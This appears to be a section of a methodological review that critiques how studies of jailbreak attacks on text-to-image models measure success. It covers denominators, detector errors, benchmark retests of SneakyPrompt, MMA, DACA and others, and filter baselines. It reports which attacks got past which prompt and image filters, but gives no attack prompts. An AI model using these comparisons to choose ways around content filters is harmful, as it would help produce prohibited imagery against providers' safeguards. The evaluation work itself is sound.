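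The formula treats the 4,000 images as independent, although they come from only 200 prompts. That is fine for a claim about those 200 prompts, but for a claim about nudity prompts in general, 20 images of one prompt provide less information than one image each of 20 prompts. The usual correction divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two images from the same prompt. The re-emergence figures imply a *ρ* of roughly 0.4 for ESD and 0.3 for RECELER. At 0.3, the 4,000 images are equivalent to about 600 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 1.4 points, which is larger than the gap. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, since both methods were tested on the same prompts, but it requires the results for each prompt.

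The evidence that ESD works better than RECELER is stronger with Open-NSFW2. The gap over twenty seeds is 4.6 points, with a standard error of 0.8 points, or about 2.1 after the same correction. Five students labelled images from 100 prompts with 20 seeds each, and they also found fewer nude images for ESD (480 out of 2,000) than for RECELER (660). RECELER's small lead on one seed was therefore probably luck. However, the students labelled 24% of ESD's images as nude, while NudeNet flagged 5.3% on the full set of prompts, so the choice of detector may matter far more here than the number of seeds.

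The margin beside a result does not always cover these sources of error. The paper's main results give ESD's failures as 510 ± 10, where 10 is the standard deviation over ten runs of the experiment. All ten runs used the same 200 prompts, so the margin shows how repeatable the result is on those prompts but is little guide to how much it would change with different prompts.

### Which attempts belong in the denominator

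Success rates also depend on the denominator. Against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, for example, SneakyPrompt's main attack succeeded on 100% of requests but only about 10% of queries. The rate per request matters more to an attacker who can keep trying, and the rate per query to a company that hopes to notice the failed attempts.

Dividing by only the prompts that pass a filter can reverse a comparison between attacks. Li and colleagues divide by all 150 original requests, so a blocked prompt counts as a failure. In one test, with a text classifier in front of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and MHSC as the detector, their own attack had an ASR-4 of 50% and U3-Attack had 12.7%. But only 22 of the U3-Attack prompts passed the classifier, and 19 of those (86%) produced a harmful image. For their own attack, 113 prompts passed and 75 of those (66%) produced one. A reader who saw only the second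 pair of rates would wrongly conclude that U3-Attack was the greater danger to the whole system.

Researchers can also remove prompts before the test begins. For the commercial services, Yan and colleagues made 10 adversarial prompts for each of 30 target prompts, which should give 300. They kept the 245 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the target and calculated the success rates on these. The rate on Leonardo.Ai was 70.6%, or 173 successes. If the 55 missing prompts had all failed, the rate over 300 would have been 58% on Leonardo.Ai, and 31% instead of 37.6% on DALL·E 3.

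The screening can reasonably be counted as part of the attack, since it only compares texts. An attacker can do it before sending anything to the service and would have no reason to send the weaker prompts. But the 70.6% can't be fairly compared with the rate of an attack that had to count every prompt it produced, because screening for similarity to the request favours prompts that are likely to meet one of the conditions for success. Researchers should either apply the same screen to every attack or report the rate before and after screening.

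There were 30 original requests, not 245 or 300, and each had at most 10 adversarial prompts. The 173 successes on Leonardo.Ai must therefore cover at least 18 requests and could cover all 30, so the share of requests that the attack could fulfil is between 60% and 100%.

The denominator can change within one paper. Mustafa and colleagues use ASR-4 per prompt for Stable Diffusion, but for Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen they report the rate over 150 attempts for each type of attack, "using various prompts". Each attempt could use a new prompt or repeat an old one, and 150 attempts are much weaker evidence if they use 10 prompts rather than 150. Four of the 20 percentages also don't fit 150 attempts. For instance, 62.33% would mean 93.5 successes. Perhaps some figures are averages over two raters or two rounds of testing.

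### Dates and versions for hosted services

Anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion 1.4 today gets the same model that researchers tested in 2022, and can repeat the test with the same seeds. But the owner of a hosted service can change the generator or either filter at any time, often under the same product name. Mustafa and colleagues list such changes as a limitation, but they give neither test dates nor exact versions for the four services, so nobody can tell which version of Sora the 74% success rate applies to. If a later test gave 40%, the reason could be a better filter, a different generator or a different set of prompts.

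Li and colleagues are more precise, naming the model as GPT-image-2 and saying they consulted its documentation on 1 May 2026. The dates of the first and last queries would be even more useful, since a company may update its filter during an experiment. If researchers run one attack in April and another in June, an update in May could look like a difference between the attacks. They can guard against this by alternating between the attacks and repeating a few of the first prompts at the end.

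A paper should also state the safety settings and whether the researchers used the app or the programming interface, since the app and the interface may have different filters. Mustafa and colleagues report using the public interfaces with the default settings. Even with these details, a result on a hosted service is evidence only that the service had a weakness on certain dates. The system tested may no longer exist when the paper comes out, and the company can reasonably reply that it has since fixed the weakness.

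### A persistent attacker and an ordinary user

"Any of *N*" is the right measure for an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one harmful picture. It matters most for open models, where another attempt takes only a little computing time. The measure means little without *N*, since any prompt with some chance of success will succeed eventually. At ESD's re-emergence rate of 7% per image, someone who tried 20 seeds could have up to a 77% chance of getting at least one nude image, and less if the nude images come mostly from a few prompts. On a hosted service, *N* should reflect how many attempts a user can make before the company suspends the account, a number outsiders usually don't know. A curve of the success rate against *N* would let readers choose the value that fits their case.

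The rate per image is better for measuring ordinary exposure. If a service returns one image per prompt and 2% of the images for some kind of prompt are harmful, a million such prompts will produce about 20,000 harmful images. "Any of four" could give a rate of almost 8%, which overstates how often a user who asks for one picture will see a harmful one. It would be the right figure for a service that shows four pictures at once, because the user sees all four.

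Counting an attack as successful if any of *N* images is harmful also magnifies the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless image, independently of the others. An attack that never works would then have an ASR-1 of 5%, an ASR-4 of 19% and a 64% success rate with twenty images. ASR-4-2, which requires two harmful images out of four, would be only 1.4%, so it gives some protection against false positives as well as showing whether an attack works reliably. The protection is weaker in practice, because a detector that misreads one image may also misread similar ones.

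If researchers generate several images per prompt and publish how many were harmful for each prompt, readers can calculate ASR-4-1, ASR-4-2 and the rate per image, along with a standard error that accounts for differences between prompts. Researchers need to publish only these counts, not the prompts or images.

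## JailbreakDiffBench's retest of published attacks

Researchers who propose an attack usually choose their own test prompts, filters and judge, so their success rates don't show which attack works best. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin et al., ICCV 2025) tested five published attacks using the same prompts, filters and judge. No attack succeeded on more than 8.25% of the prompts. SneakyPrompt, which had bypassed Stable Diffusion's own filter for every request in its original tests, succeeded on 7% to 8%.

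A lower rate in a retest does not prove that the original figure was wrong. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers attacks on AI models more generally, also reports failing to reproduce some published success rates and points to differences in models and evaluation settings. In the image retest, the filters, the counting rule and the lack of a baseline all affect what the low rates mean.

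### What people found in the I2P prompts

Jin and colleagues first checked the prompts used in such tests. Five annotators labeled each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P with one of nine risk labels, or with "others" if the prompt was safe or irrelevant. A label needed three of the five votes. If none had three, the annotators discussed the prompt until they agreed.

| Label after relabelling | Prompts | Share |
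|---|---|---|
| Safe or irrelevant | 1,708 | 36.3% |
| Copyright infringement | 1,651 | 35.1% |
| Political content or disinformation | 482 | 10.2% |
| Shocking content | 372 | 7.9% |
| Illegal activities | 208 | 4.4% |
| Nudity or sexual content | 122 | 2.6% |
| Physical harm or violence | 114 | 2.4% |
| Hate, harassment or abuse | 46 | 1.0% |

Removing the first two rows leaves 1,344 prompts, or 28.6% of the collection. The share labelled as sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, partly because the original labels came from the search words used to find each prompt, while the annotators judged the content requested in the text.

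Some of the 1,651 copyright prompts may also ask for violence or nudity. The copyright category covers famous characters, brand logos and copyrighted artwork, and each prompt has only one label, since the category counts add up to exactly 4,703. A request for a cartoon character covered in blood could be labeled as either copyright or shocking content.

A harmless text can also produce a harmful picture. Even if the 1,344 prompts always gave a harmful image and the detectors wrongly flagged 9% of all the other images, roughly their false positive rate, only 35% of images would be flagged. Schramowski and colleagues measured 39% without safeguards, so some of the prompts that the annotators called safe or assigned to copyright must have produced pictures that the detectors were right to flag, at least by the detectors' own standard. The relabelling therefore doesn't undermine I2P for measuring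 ordinary use.

Including harmless prompts in the collection can inflate an attack's bypass rate. Suppose only 28.6% of the prompts are counted as prohibited, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The bypass rate on the full collection would be 71%, made up of 67.8% harmless prompts and 2.9% prohibited ones. The filter would look almost useless despite blocking most prohibited requests.

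Prompts that don't request prohibited content lower the success rate, if success means producing the prohibited content that the prompt asked for. An attack that works on half of the prohibited requests has a success rate of only 14% on the full I2P collection. No attack could exceed 28.6%, the share of prompts that request prohibited content. On the roughly 830 prompts that I2P labels sexual, the limit would be about 15%, because the annotators found only 122 requests for sexual content in the whole collection. A paper that uses I2P can therefore report a high bypass rate and a low success rate mainly because of the prompts.

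Other collections have the same problem. The annotators put 74% of 500 prompts from the message board 4chan in "others". Jin and colleagues had selected about 2,000 prompts that an automatic scorer rated the most harmful in DiffusionDB, a large set of real users' prompts, and the annotators put 55% of these in "others" too. They put none of SneakyPrompt's 200 machine-written target prompts there. Prompts written to request prohibited content are less natural than collected ones but make better targets.

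### Five attacks on the same 400 prompts

Jin and colleagues retested three black-box attacks (SneakyPrompt, PGJ and DACA) and two white-box attacks (MMA and Ring-A-Bell). They used 50 prompts from each of eight categories, leaving out copyright because people would find it hard to verify a detector's judgement on it. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, filtered the prompts, and MHSC, the classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, filtered the images. GPT-4o then judged whether the images were harmful.

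These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. All the rates except those for alignment are multiples of 0.25%, or one prompt in 400, so they convert to whole numbers of prompts.

| Attack | Passed both filters | Judged harmful | Confirmed by people | Images aligned with the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% (228) | 8.25% (33) | 8.00% (32) | 30.00% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% (28) | 7.00% (28) | 6.75% (27) | 30.09% |
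| PGJ | 51.75% (207) | 5.75% (23) | 5.50% (22) | 37.20% |
| MMA | 4.75% (19) | 4.75% (19) | 4.75% (19) | 58.42% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% (2) | 0.50% (2) | 0% (0) | 35.00% |

PGJ got 207 prompts past the filters, but GPT-4o classified only 23 of the resulting images as harmful. A paper that reported only the bypass rate would make PGJ look about seven times as effective as SneakyPrompt, although SneakyPrompt produced more harmful images. Averaged across the seven models in the results table, SneakyPrompt had the highest success rate (7.7%), followed by DACA (6.4%), MMA (4.8%), PGJ (4.0%) and Ring-A-Bell (0.6%). The differences on a single model are small. For example, DACA led SneakyPrompt by five prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which could easily be due to chance.

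Jin and colleagues say the low human-verified rates suggest that "human annotators often do not verify the outputs as harmful". Their figures contradict this. People rejected one of the judge's 23 successes for PGJ and one of its 33 for DACA. Over all seven models and five attacks, they confirmed 614 of 657, or 93%. Nearly all of the drop in success rates comes earlier, between passing the filters and the judge's verdict.

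That loss could have several causes. A reworded request may no longer lead the model to draw the prohibited content, which would also explain why the prompt filter let it through. The image filter may have removed the most obviously harmful pictures, leaving mostly harmless ones for the judge. GPT-4o may also have missed some harmful images. The bypass rate combines both filters, so it can't distinguish between the first two explanations. Reporting how many prompts passed the prompt filter and how many images passed the image filter would help tell them apart.

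The equal rates in the other three rows are harder to explain. SneakyPrompt, MMA and Ring-A-Bell have identical bypass and success rates on every model. Over the seven models, 367 of their prompts passed the filters, and GPT-4o classified all 367 images as harmful. For PGJ and DACA, it classified 290 out of 2,985 as harmful, or 10%. In a separate test of detectors, GPT-4o missed 14% of harmful images. At that rate, it should have missed about 50 of the 367 even if all of them were harmful.

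The bypass column for these three attacks may count only the prompts that went on to succeed. People confirmed 344 of the 367 as harmful, which suggests the success rates are roughly right and the bypass rates are too low. Until someone explains the equality, the bypass rates of these three attacks can't be fairly compared with those of PGJ and DACA.

### What the human check could find

The human-verified rate never exceeds the automatic one in any of the 35 rows. It can't, because of how Jin and colleagues define it in their supplement. With *n* adversarial prompts, the two rates are

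ASR = (1/*n*) Σ *Cp*(*p*) × *Ci*(*D*(*p*)) × *Judge*(*D*(*p*))

HASR = (1/*n*) Σ *Cp*(*p*) × *Ci*(*D*(*p*)) × *Judge*(*D*(*p*)) × *Human*(*D*(*p*))

where HASR is the human-verified attack success rate and *Cp*, *Ci* and *D* are the two filters and the generator, as in the first section. *Judge* and *Human* are 1 if GPT-4o and the annotators call the image harmful, and 0 otherwise. If GPT-4o calls an image safe, its whole product is 0, whatever the annotators think of it.

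The check can therefore find only the judge's false positives. DACA had 195 images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that passed the filters but that GPT-4o labeled safe. If people had found 10% of those harmful, DACA's success rate would have risen from 8% to about 13%. The formula doesn't show whether the annotators looked at these images, but it could not have counted their judgments of them. Having the annotators review a random sample of the images the judge had labeled safe would have produced an estimate of the missed successes with little extra work.

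The confirmed images are harmful by a broad standard. The category for political content and disinformation includes references to political figures and famous individuals, so an ordinary picture of a well-known businessman could count as unsafe. Readers who take "harmful" to mean "violent or sexual" may therefore overestimate what the attacks achieved, even when five people checked the image.

### Alignment in the definition and in the results

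JailbreakDiffBench's formal definition of success requires the image to match the original request, but its formula for ASR does not. For the invented batch in the first section, the definition gives a success rate of 12%, while the formula would give 20%.

The figures for SneakyPrompt fit the formula. If the alignment condition applied, all 28 of its successes would have to match the requests, but the attack's alignment rate is only 30.09%. Both can be true only if the rate covers many images besides the 28. It apparently does, since the two Ring-A-Bell images that passed the filters could only give 0%, 50% or 100%, not 35%. Jin and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of adversarial prompts, but an average over 400 yes-or-no verdicts can't be 30.09%, so that calculation doesn't fit unless some of the individual scores were fractions.

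The number of successes that also match the request is therefore unknown. As a rough illustration, if each attack's successful images matched as often as its images in general, MMA would have the highest rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5, at 2.8%, ahead of DACA at 2.5% and SneakyPrompt and PGJ at 2.1% each. The real rates are probably higher, since an image with the prohibited content is more likely to match a request for it than one without, and the order of the attacks could easily change. A researcher could settle the question by publishing how many images met all the conditions at once.

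### How much the filters matter

GPT-4o-mini is a strict filter. When Jin and colleagues tested prompt filters separately, it caught 98.5% of a set of MMA's adversarial prompts, compared with 71% for OpenAI's moderation service, 63% for Microsoft's, and 13% for a list of forbidden words. This means 1.5% of the prompts would reach the image generator with GPT-4o-mini and 87% with the word list. MMA's success rate of about 5% applies to only one pair of filters, because the retest included no others.

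JailbreakDiffBench attributes Ring-A-Bell's near-total failure to random-looking tokens in its prompts, which a language model can easily detect. A filter that only looks for forbidden words would miss them. The low attack success rates came with false positives, as GPT-4o-mini also flagged 14% of harmless prompts in the same test. A company that refused that many harmless requests would probably lose many customers, so it might prefer a more lenient filter that let more attacks through.

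The filters also explain why the choice of image generator seems to make so little difference. Jin and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL as more vulnerable than newer models, citing higher bypass rates. But the seven models' bypass rates, averaged over the five attacks, all lie between 23.4% and 24.6%, and Stable Diffusion XL has the lowest. The prompt filter checks only the text, so given the same prompts it should block the same ones whichever generator comes after it. This makes bypass rates a poor way to compare generators. The average success rates, from 4.2% to 5.3%, are also too close to show much.

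Jin and colleagues don't state how many queries they allowed SneakyPrompt, or whether its search ran against GPT-4o-mini or another filter. A prompt that works against one filter may fail against another, so reusing a fixed set of prompts from an earlier search would be a much weaker test of the attack than running a new search.

### Unmodified prompts as a baseline

The retest's results table has no row for the 400 original prompts without an attack. *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes this baseline for every filter it tests, and its results show how much of an attack's apparent success rate can come from requests that would have worked anyway.

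Zhang and colleagues drew up six risk categories with 14 subcategories from the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies. They collected 12,251 prompts from earlier datasets and from GPT-4o, used language models to clarify the wording, and removed near-duplicates. People checked the category labels that GPT-4o proposed. The researchers then made four images from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, and discarded the prompts whose images didn't show the intended content. For the 6,432 that remained, they recorded which visible elements made the images risky.

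This screening fixes the main weakness of I2P as a source of targets, because every remaining prompt worked on at least one model without any filter. It also puts the two screening models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, at a disadvantage in comparisons. Zhang and colleagues later tested both with the same two seeds they had used to select the prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest risk of the eight models they compared, and the selection may explain part of the difference. The attack tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was not used for screening.

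The main measure is the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two images is risky (ASR-2-1 in the previous section's notation). A vision-language model checks the images for the risky elements recorded for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on a random subset of 700 prompts, 50 from each subcategory. The fifth attack, MJA, shares some authors with JailbreakDiffBench. The table gives the average risk ratios.

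| Filter | No attack | MMA | SneakyPrompt | DACA | PGJ | MJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| NSFW image classifier | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Q16 image classifier | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

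With the NSFW image classifier, 471 of the 700 prompts produced a risky image without any attack. SneakyPrompt raised the number to 496, so its risk ratio of 0.71 includes an increase of only 25 prompts, or about 4 percentage points. Against the keyword list, its risk ratio was only 0.17, but the baseline was 0.02, so it added about 15 percentage points.

MMA's results change even more. Its two highest risk ratios are 0.76 against the NSFW image classifier and 0.64 against the keyword list, but the attack added only 58 successful prompts against the classifier, compared with 430 against the keyword list. A fairer comparison divides these gains by the number of prompts that had failed without an attack, since an attack can't improve on a prompt that already works. By that measure, MMA converted 25% of the failed prompts against the image classifier and 63% against the keyword list.

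Zhang and colleagues conclude from the higher risk ratios that image filters are more susceptible to attacks. However, the baselines suggest that the two image filters were already stopping much less before the attacks. The five attacks raised the risk ratio by 4 to 12 points against the image filters, 4 to 33 against the text classifier and 8 to 62 against the keyword list. The NSFW image classifier mainly detects pornography, but most of the subcategories cover other things, such as weapons, drugs and company logos. An attack that produces a logo has not defeated a filter that was never meant to stop logos. On the full set of prompts, the average risk ratio was 0.79 with no filter and 0.66 with this classifier.

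Subtracting the baseline is reasonable only if an attack keeps the successes of the original prompts. The attacks here seem to do so, since none of their results falls below the baseline in any subcategory, and SneakyPrompt's results against the NSFW image classifier equal the baseline exactly in 11 of the 14 subcategories. Rewording every prompt would normally lose a few of the original successes, so Zhang and colleagues may have rewritten only the prompts that a filter stopped and counted the others as successes, although they don't say so. In other tests an attack can do worse than no attack, as Ring-A-Bell did in one by Jiang and colleagues, and subtraction then gives a negative number.

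The keyword list's low baseline is also unusual. Zhang and colleagues built the list from the test prompts, including every political figure, logo and cartoon character named in them, and it flagged 93% of the full set. The list of forbidden words that Jin and colleagues tested on their own prompts flagged 16%. A company can't write its list from requests it hasn't yet seen, so a real word list would have a higher baseline and leave an attack less to gain. The two figures for this filter are also inconsistent. The average risk ratio is 0.12 on the full set and 0.02 on the supposedly random subset, and that gap is too large to be due to chance.

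The two benchmarks show how much a success rate depends on the safeguards. DACA succeeded on 8% of prompts in the retest on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the second benchmark, on the very similar version 1.4, its risk ratio ranged from 0.03 with all four filters to 0.75 with the NSFW image classifier alone. The prompts, the judge and the number of images also differed between the benchmarks, but only the filter changed within the second. The judge can matter just as much. In tests on language models, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found an average success rate of 96.0% for one type of attack when keyword matching was used to judge the responses, and 2.7% when a model judged them.

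Separate tests of the filters give a rough estimate of the retest's missing baseline, the result for unmodified prompts. Averaged over the eight categories, GPT-4o-mini failed to flag 17% of unmodified harmful prompts, or about 67 of the 400. MHSC missed 46% of harmful images. If each of the 67 prompts produced a harmful picture, about 31 would reach the user, or 8%, compared with DACA's 33. The true number is probably lower, because a harmful request doesn't always produce a harmful picture, and GPT-4o-mini's instructions may have differed in the retest. Still, some of the five attacks may have done no better than the original prompts. Running those 400 prompts through the same filters and judge would show which.

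## Nudity detectors that disagree about the same images

In *TEA* (2026), Farashah, Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts from the MMA attack through FLUX.1 [dev] and scored the images with two detectors. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of them as nude, while LlavaGuard rated only 11.5% as nude or sexually explicit. The detectors disagreed about at least 564 of the 1,000 images, and a paper could report either percentage as the attack's success rate.

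These figures make NudeNet look too sensitive, but in another test it missed about half of the nude images. Its errors depend on which body parts the researchers count as nudity, what confidence threshold they set, and what kind of images they test.

### How a list of body parts becomes a verdict

Most of these papers use the version of NudeNet that locates body parts. It gives each one it finds a location, a label such as "exposed buttocks" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers choose a set of labels *C* and a threshold *τ*, and count the image as nude if

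max *s*(*c*) ≥ *τ*, over all labels *c* in *C*

where *s*(*c*) is the highest score for that label. One confident detection is therefore enough, whatever else the picture shows. The score is also not the probability that the image is nude, so a threshold of 0.6 has no meaning outside NudeNet.

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted six NudeNet labels as nudity, which they describe as the common choice: exposed female breasts, female genitalia, male genitalia, buttocks, anus and male chest. NudeNet also has labels for exposed feet, armpits and bellies, but counting those too would class many people in summer clothes as nude.

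Thresholds also vary. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.45 for all its nudity tests. Farashah and colleagues use 0.6, except on the MMA prompts, where they follow an earlier paper and use 0.45. *VisualErase* uses 0.45 when NudeNet is the only criterion and 0.70 when it is one part of a stricter rule.

Suppose NudeNet finds an exposed male chest (0.64), belly (0.81) and feet (0.52) in a picture of a man on a beach. With Liu and colleagues' six labels, the picture counts as nude at a threshold of 0.45 or 0.6 but not at 0.70. It wouldn't count as nude at any of these thresholds if the male chest label were dropped, but would at all three if exposed bellies also counted.

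A lower threshold flags at least as many images as a higher one. The average success rates in *TEA* therefore mix a looser standard with a stricter one, because they combine MMA with two other collections of prompts. On the I2P prompts, Farashah and colleagues counted detections instead of images, and their erasure method left 8 detections across 4,703 images. One image can produce several detections, so this count can't be converted into a share of images.

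### Five success rates for one model and one attack

Several papers have tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the MMA prompts without any erasure, so their results should be similar. One of them, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026), used a vision-language model to classify images as safe, partly violating, fully violating or irrelevant. For this paper, the table gives the share of images classified as fully violating.

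| Paper | Evaluator | Images counted as nude |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | NudeNet at 0.45 | 95.7% |
| Farashah and colleagues | NudeNet at 0.45 | 93.2% |
| *VisualErase* | NudeNet at 0.45 | 70.9% |
| Kil and colleagues | Vision-language model | 63.8% |
| *VisualErase* | Recognisability rule | 34.8% |

The first three papers used the same detector and threshold, but their results differ by up to 25 percentage points. Each generated its own images, so random seeds explain some of the difference, but they can't explain 25 points with about 1,000 prompts. The papers may have used different NudeNet versions, labels or image generator settings. Naming the detector and threshold is therefore not enough for someone else to repeat the measurement.

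The gap is even larger on FLUX.1 [dev]. Jain and colleagues reported 11.8% on the MMA prompts, while Farashah and colleagues reported 67.9%, again with NudeNet at 0.45. The gap may be smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.4 because that model produces more plainly nude images, which any version of the detector will flag. If most of the FLUX images show bare skin without nudity, as LlavaGuard's 11.5% suggests, small differences in detector version or labels could change hundreds of verdicts. Different generation settings could also explain the gap.

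### Rescoring studies that found false alarms

Farashah and colleagues rescored their images because one result looked wrong. After they transferred their erasure method to FLUX.1 [dev], NudeNet still flagged 48% of the images from the Ring-A-Bell attack, far more than on the other two collections. They looked at flagged images and found clothed people, with NudeNet's detections on the upper chest, midriff and shoulders. They then scored the images from all three collections with LlavaGuard, counting an image only if LlavaGuard rated it unsafe because of nudity or sexual content. (P4D is another published attack.)

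| Prompts | NudeNet, before erasure | NudeNet, after erasure | LlavaGuard, before erasure | LlavaGuard, after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

On Ring-A-Bell, the method removed a third of the nudity according to NudeNet and almost two thirds according to LlavaGuard. Before erasure, MMA is more successful than P4D according to NudeNet but less successful according to LlavaGuard. The lower NudeNet threshold for MMA may partly explain the different rankings.

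Farashah and colleagues suggest that the higher resolution and more realistic skin of FLUX images may trigger a body-part detector more easily. Their published examples show that false alarms occur, but they did not have people label a sample of the images, so nobody knows how many of the 564 or more disagreements were NudeNet's mistakes. Some may be nude images that LlavaGuard missed.

*VisualErase* comes closer to answering this because it checked its alternative against labelled images. It counts an image as nude only if female breasts, genitalia, the anus or bare buttocks are recognisable. Male chests, underwear, suggestive poses and anatomy hidden by strong blur or a mosaic do not count. Its rule uses LlavaGuard's answers to two questions, whether the image shows recognisable anatomy and whether the whole picture is a nude. Both answers must be a sufficiently confident yes, and either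 the anatomy answer must be especially confident or NudeNet must score at least 0.70.

The researchers applied the rule to images that their own erased model generated under an attack called UDA. NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 had flagged 36 of 118 cases, and the rule flagged none. Their examples of false alarms include male torsos, covered people, armour, puppets, abstract skin-like textures and patches that resemble censorship blur.

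The researchers chose the rule's cut-offs using 83 labelled images, without knowing which model or attack had produced each one. The rule found 15 of the 19 nude images and flagged none of the 64 others. The researchers chose to accept some misses in order to avoid false alarms. Nineteen nude images are too few to measure the miss rate well, and the results may overstate the rule's accuracy because it was tuned on the same images. The researchers also left out ambiguous images, on which detectors are most likely to disagree.

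Even so, the misses probably don't explain the zero. If the rule misses 21% of nude images, it would miss two out of two about 4% of the time and 36 out of 36 almost never. This reasoning would fail only if the rule were especially likely to miss nudity in the kind of image this model produces.

The erased model sometimes covers a body with clothes and sometimes draws a blur where the anatomy would be. The researchers' rule counts strong blur as success because nobody can recognise the anatomy, so NudeNet's detections on such images are errors by that definition. But a company might still not want to show its users a picture that looks like censored pornography, and for that company the detections are arguably useful warnings.

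### A test in which NudeNet missed nearly half the nudity

Liu and colleagues tested NudeNet on images with known labels from three sources: the photographs its developers had used, a web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, and images generated by Stable Diffusion. Its accuracy was between 75% and 78%, and nearly all its errors were failures to flag nudity.

| Images | Nude images caught | Flagged images that were nude | Harmless images flagged |
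|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 49.9% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| Web images | 51.1% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| Generated images | 56.9% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall, which also imply that half the images in each set were nude. In a set of 1,000 generated images, NudeNet would have missed about 216 of the 500 nude images and wrongly flagged one harmless image. Q16, which Liu and colleagues say covers nudity among other harms, caught only 6% of the generated nude images.

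Liu and colleagues made the generated nude images from prompts that asked for nudity. If some came out clothed and nobody removed them, NudeNet was right not to flag them. This would not explain the misses among real photographs, which were slightly more common.

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, students labelled 24% of ESD's images as nude, while NudeNet flagged 5.3% on a larger set of prompts. *VisualErase* reports almost the reverse for ESD on ordinary prompts, where NudeNet flagged 21.2% and the recognisability rule flagged 2.5%. Both papers used ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so neither the erasure method nor the image generator explains why NudeNet gave the lower figure in one paper and the higher figure in the other.

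### Why the errors run in both directions

The harmless images differed greatly between these tests. In Liu and colleagues' test, they were ordinary pictures or came from prompts that did not mention nudity, and NudeNet flagged fewer than 1% of them. In *VisualErase*, they came from prompts that asked for nudity, given to a model altered to avoid producing it. Such images often contain a person, a lot of skin and a pose typical of nude pictures. They are especially hard for a nudity detector to classify correctly, and tests of concept erasure consist largely of them.

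The ratio of misses to false alarms also depends on how many of the images are nude. If only 10 of 1,000 generated images were nude, a detector with the error rates in the last row of the table would miss four and wrongly flag two. With 500 nude images, the ratio was about 200 to 1. As an erasure method improves, there are fewer nude images to miss, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged images.

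The definitions of nudity also differ. A bare male chest counts as nudity under Liu and colleagues' six labels but as a false alarm in *VisualErase*. The studies also use different reference standards (the students, the prompt-based labels and the recognisability rule), so "miss" and "false alarm" do not mean quite the same thing in each. Raising a detector's threshold also produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

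Which detector is stricter also varies between studies. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) studied attacks that use a picture as part of the prompt, and scored the results with both NudeNet and Stable Diffusion's own image filter. At the attack's full strength, NudeNet flagged at least 54% of the images on every model, and the filter flagged at least 77%. But in *From Seed to Harvest*, NudeNet flagged 51% on one group of prompts and the same filter flagged only 1.5%. The filter looks for sexual content in the picture as a whole, so it can flag a scene without a visible body part, or miss a body part in an otherwise ordinary scene.

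Detectors also have no category for images that show nothing recognisable. Kil and colleagues found that NudeNet and Q16 often pass noise-like images as safe. They sorted images into their own four groups and tested the erasure method RECE on 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts. RECE produced no full violations, compared with 14% for ESD, but 46% of its images were irrelevant to the request, compared with 8% of ESD's. An attack's success rate should count meaningless noise as harmless, but that rate is not enough for choosing an erasure method, because a model that produced only noise would score perfectly.

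### Correcting a success rate for known errors

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can estimate how many images are really harmful. The first section gave the share that a detector flags as TPR × *h* + FPR × (1 − *h*), where *h* is the true share of harmful images. Solving for *h* gives

true rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For example, suppose a detector catches 80% of harmful images, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 350 images out of 1,000. The true share of harmful images is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 40%. The 400 harmful images produce 320 correct flags and the 600 harmless ones produce 30 false flags, which makes 350 in total.

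Jin and colleagues measured the error rates of several image detectors for *JailbreakDiffBench*, across many kinds of harm. GPT-4o missed 14% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged only a few per cent of the harmless ones, while Q16 missed more than half of the harmful images. At these error rates, if a detector flags 30% of an attack's images, the share that is actually harmful is about 32% if the detector is GPT-4o and about 68% if it is Q16. Two papers using different detectors could therefore report the same success rate even though one attack worked about twice as often as the other.

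The correction works only if the error rates apply to the new images, and they may not. With the rates that Liu and colleagues measured for Q16 on generated nudity, the same flagged rate of 30% would imply a true rate of 582%. A researcher can tell from this impossible result that the error rates came from the wrong kind of image, but could easily miss the problem if the result were wrong but plausible.

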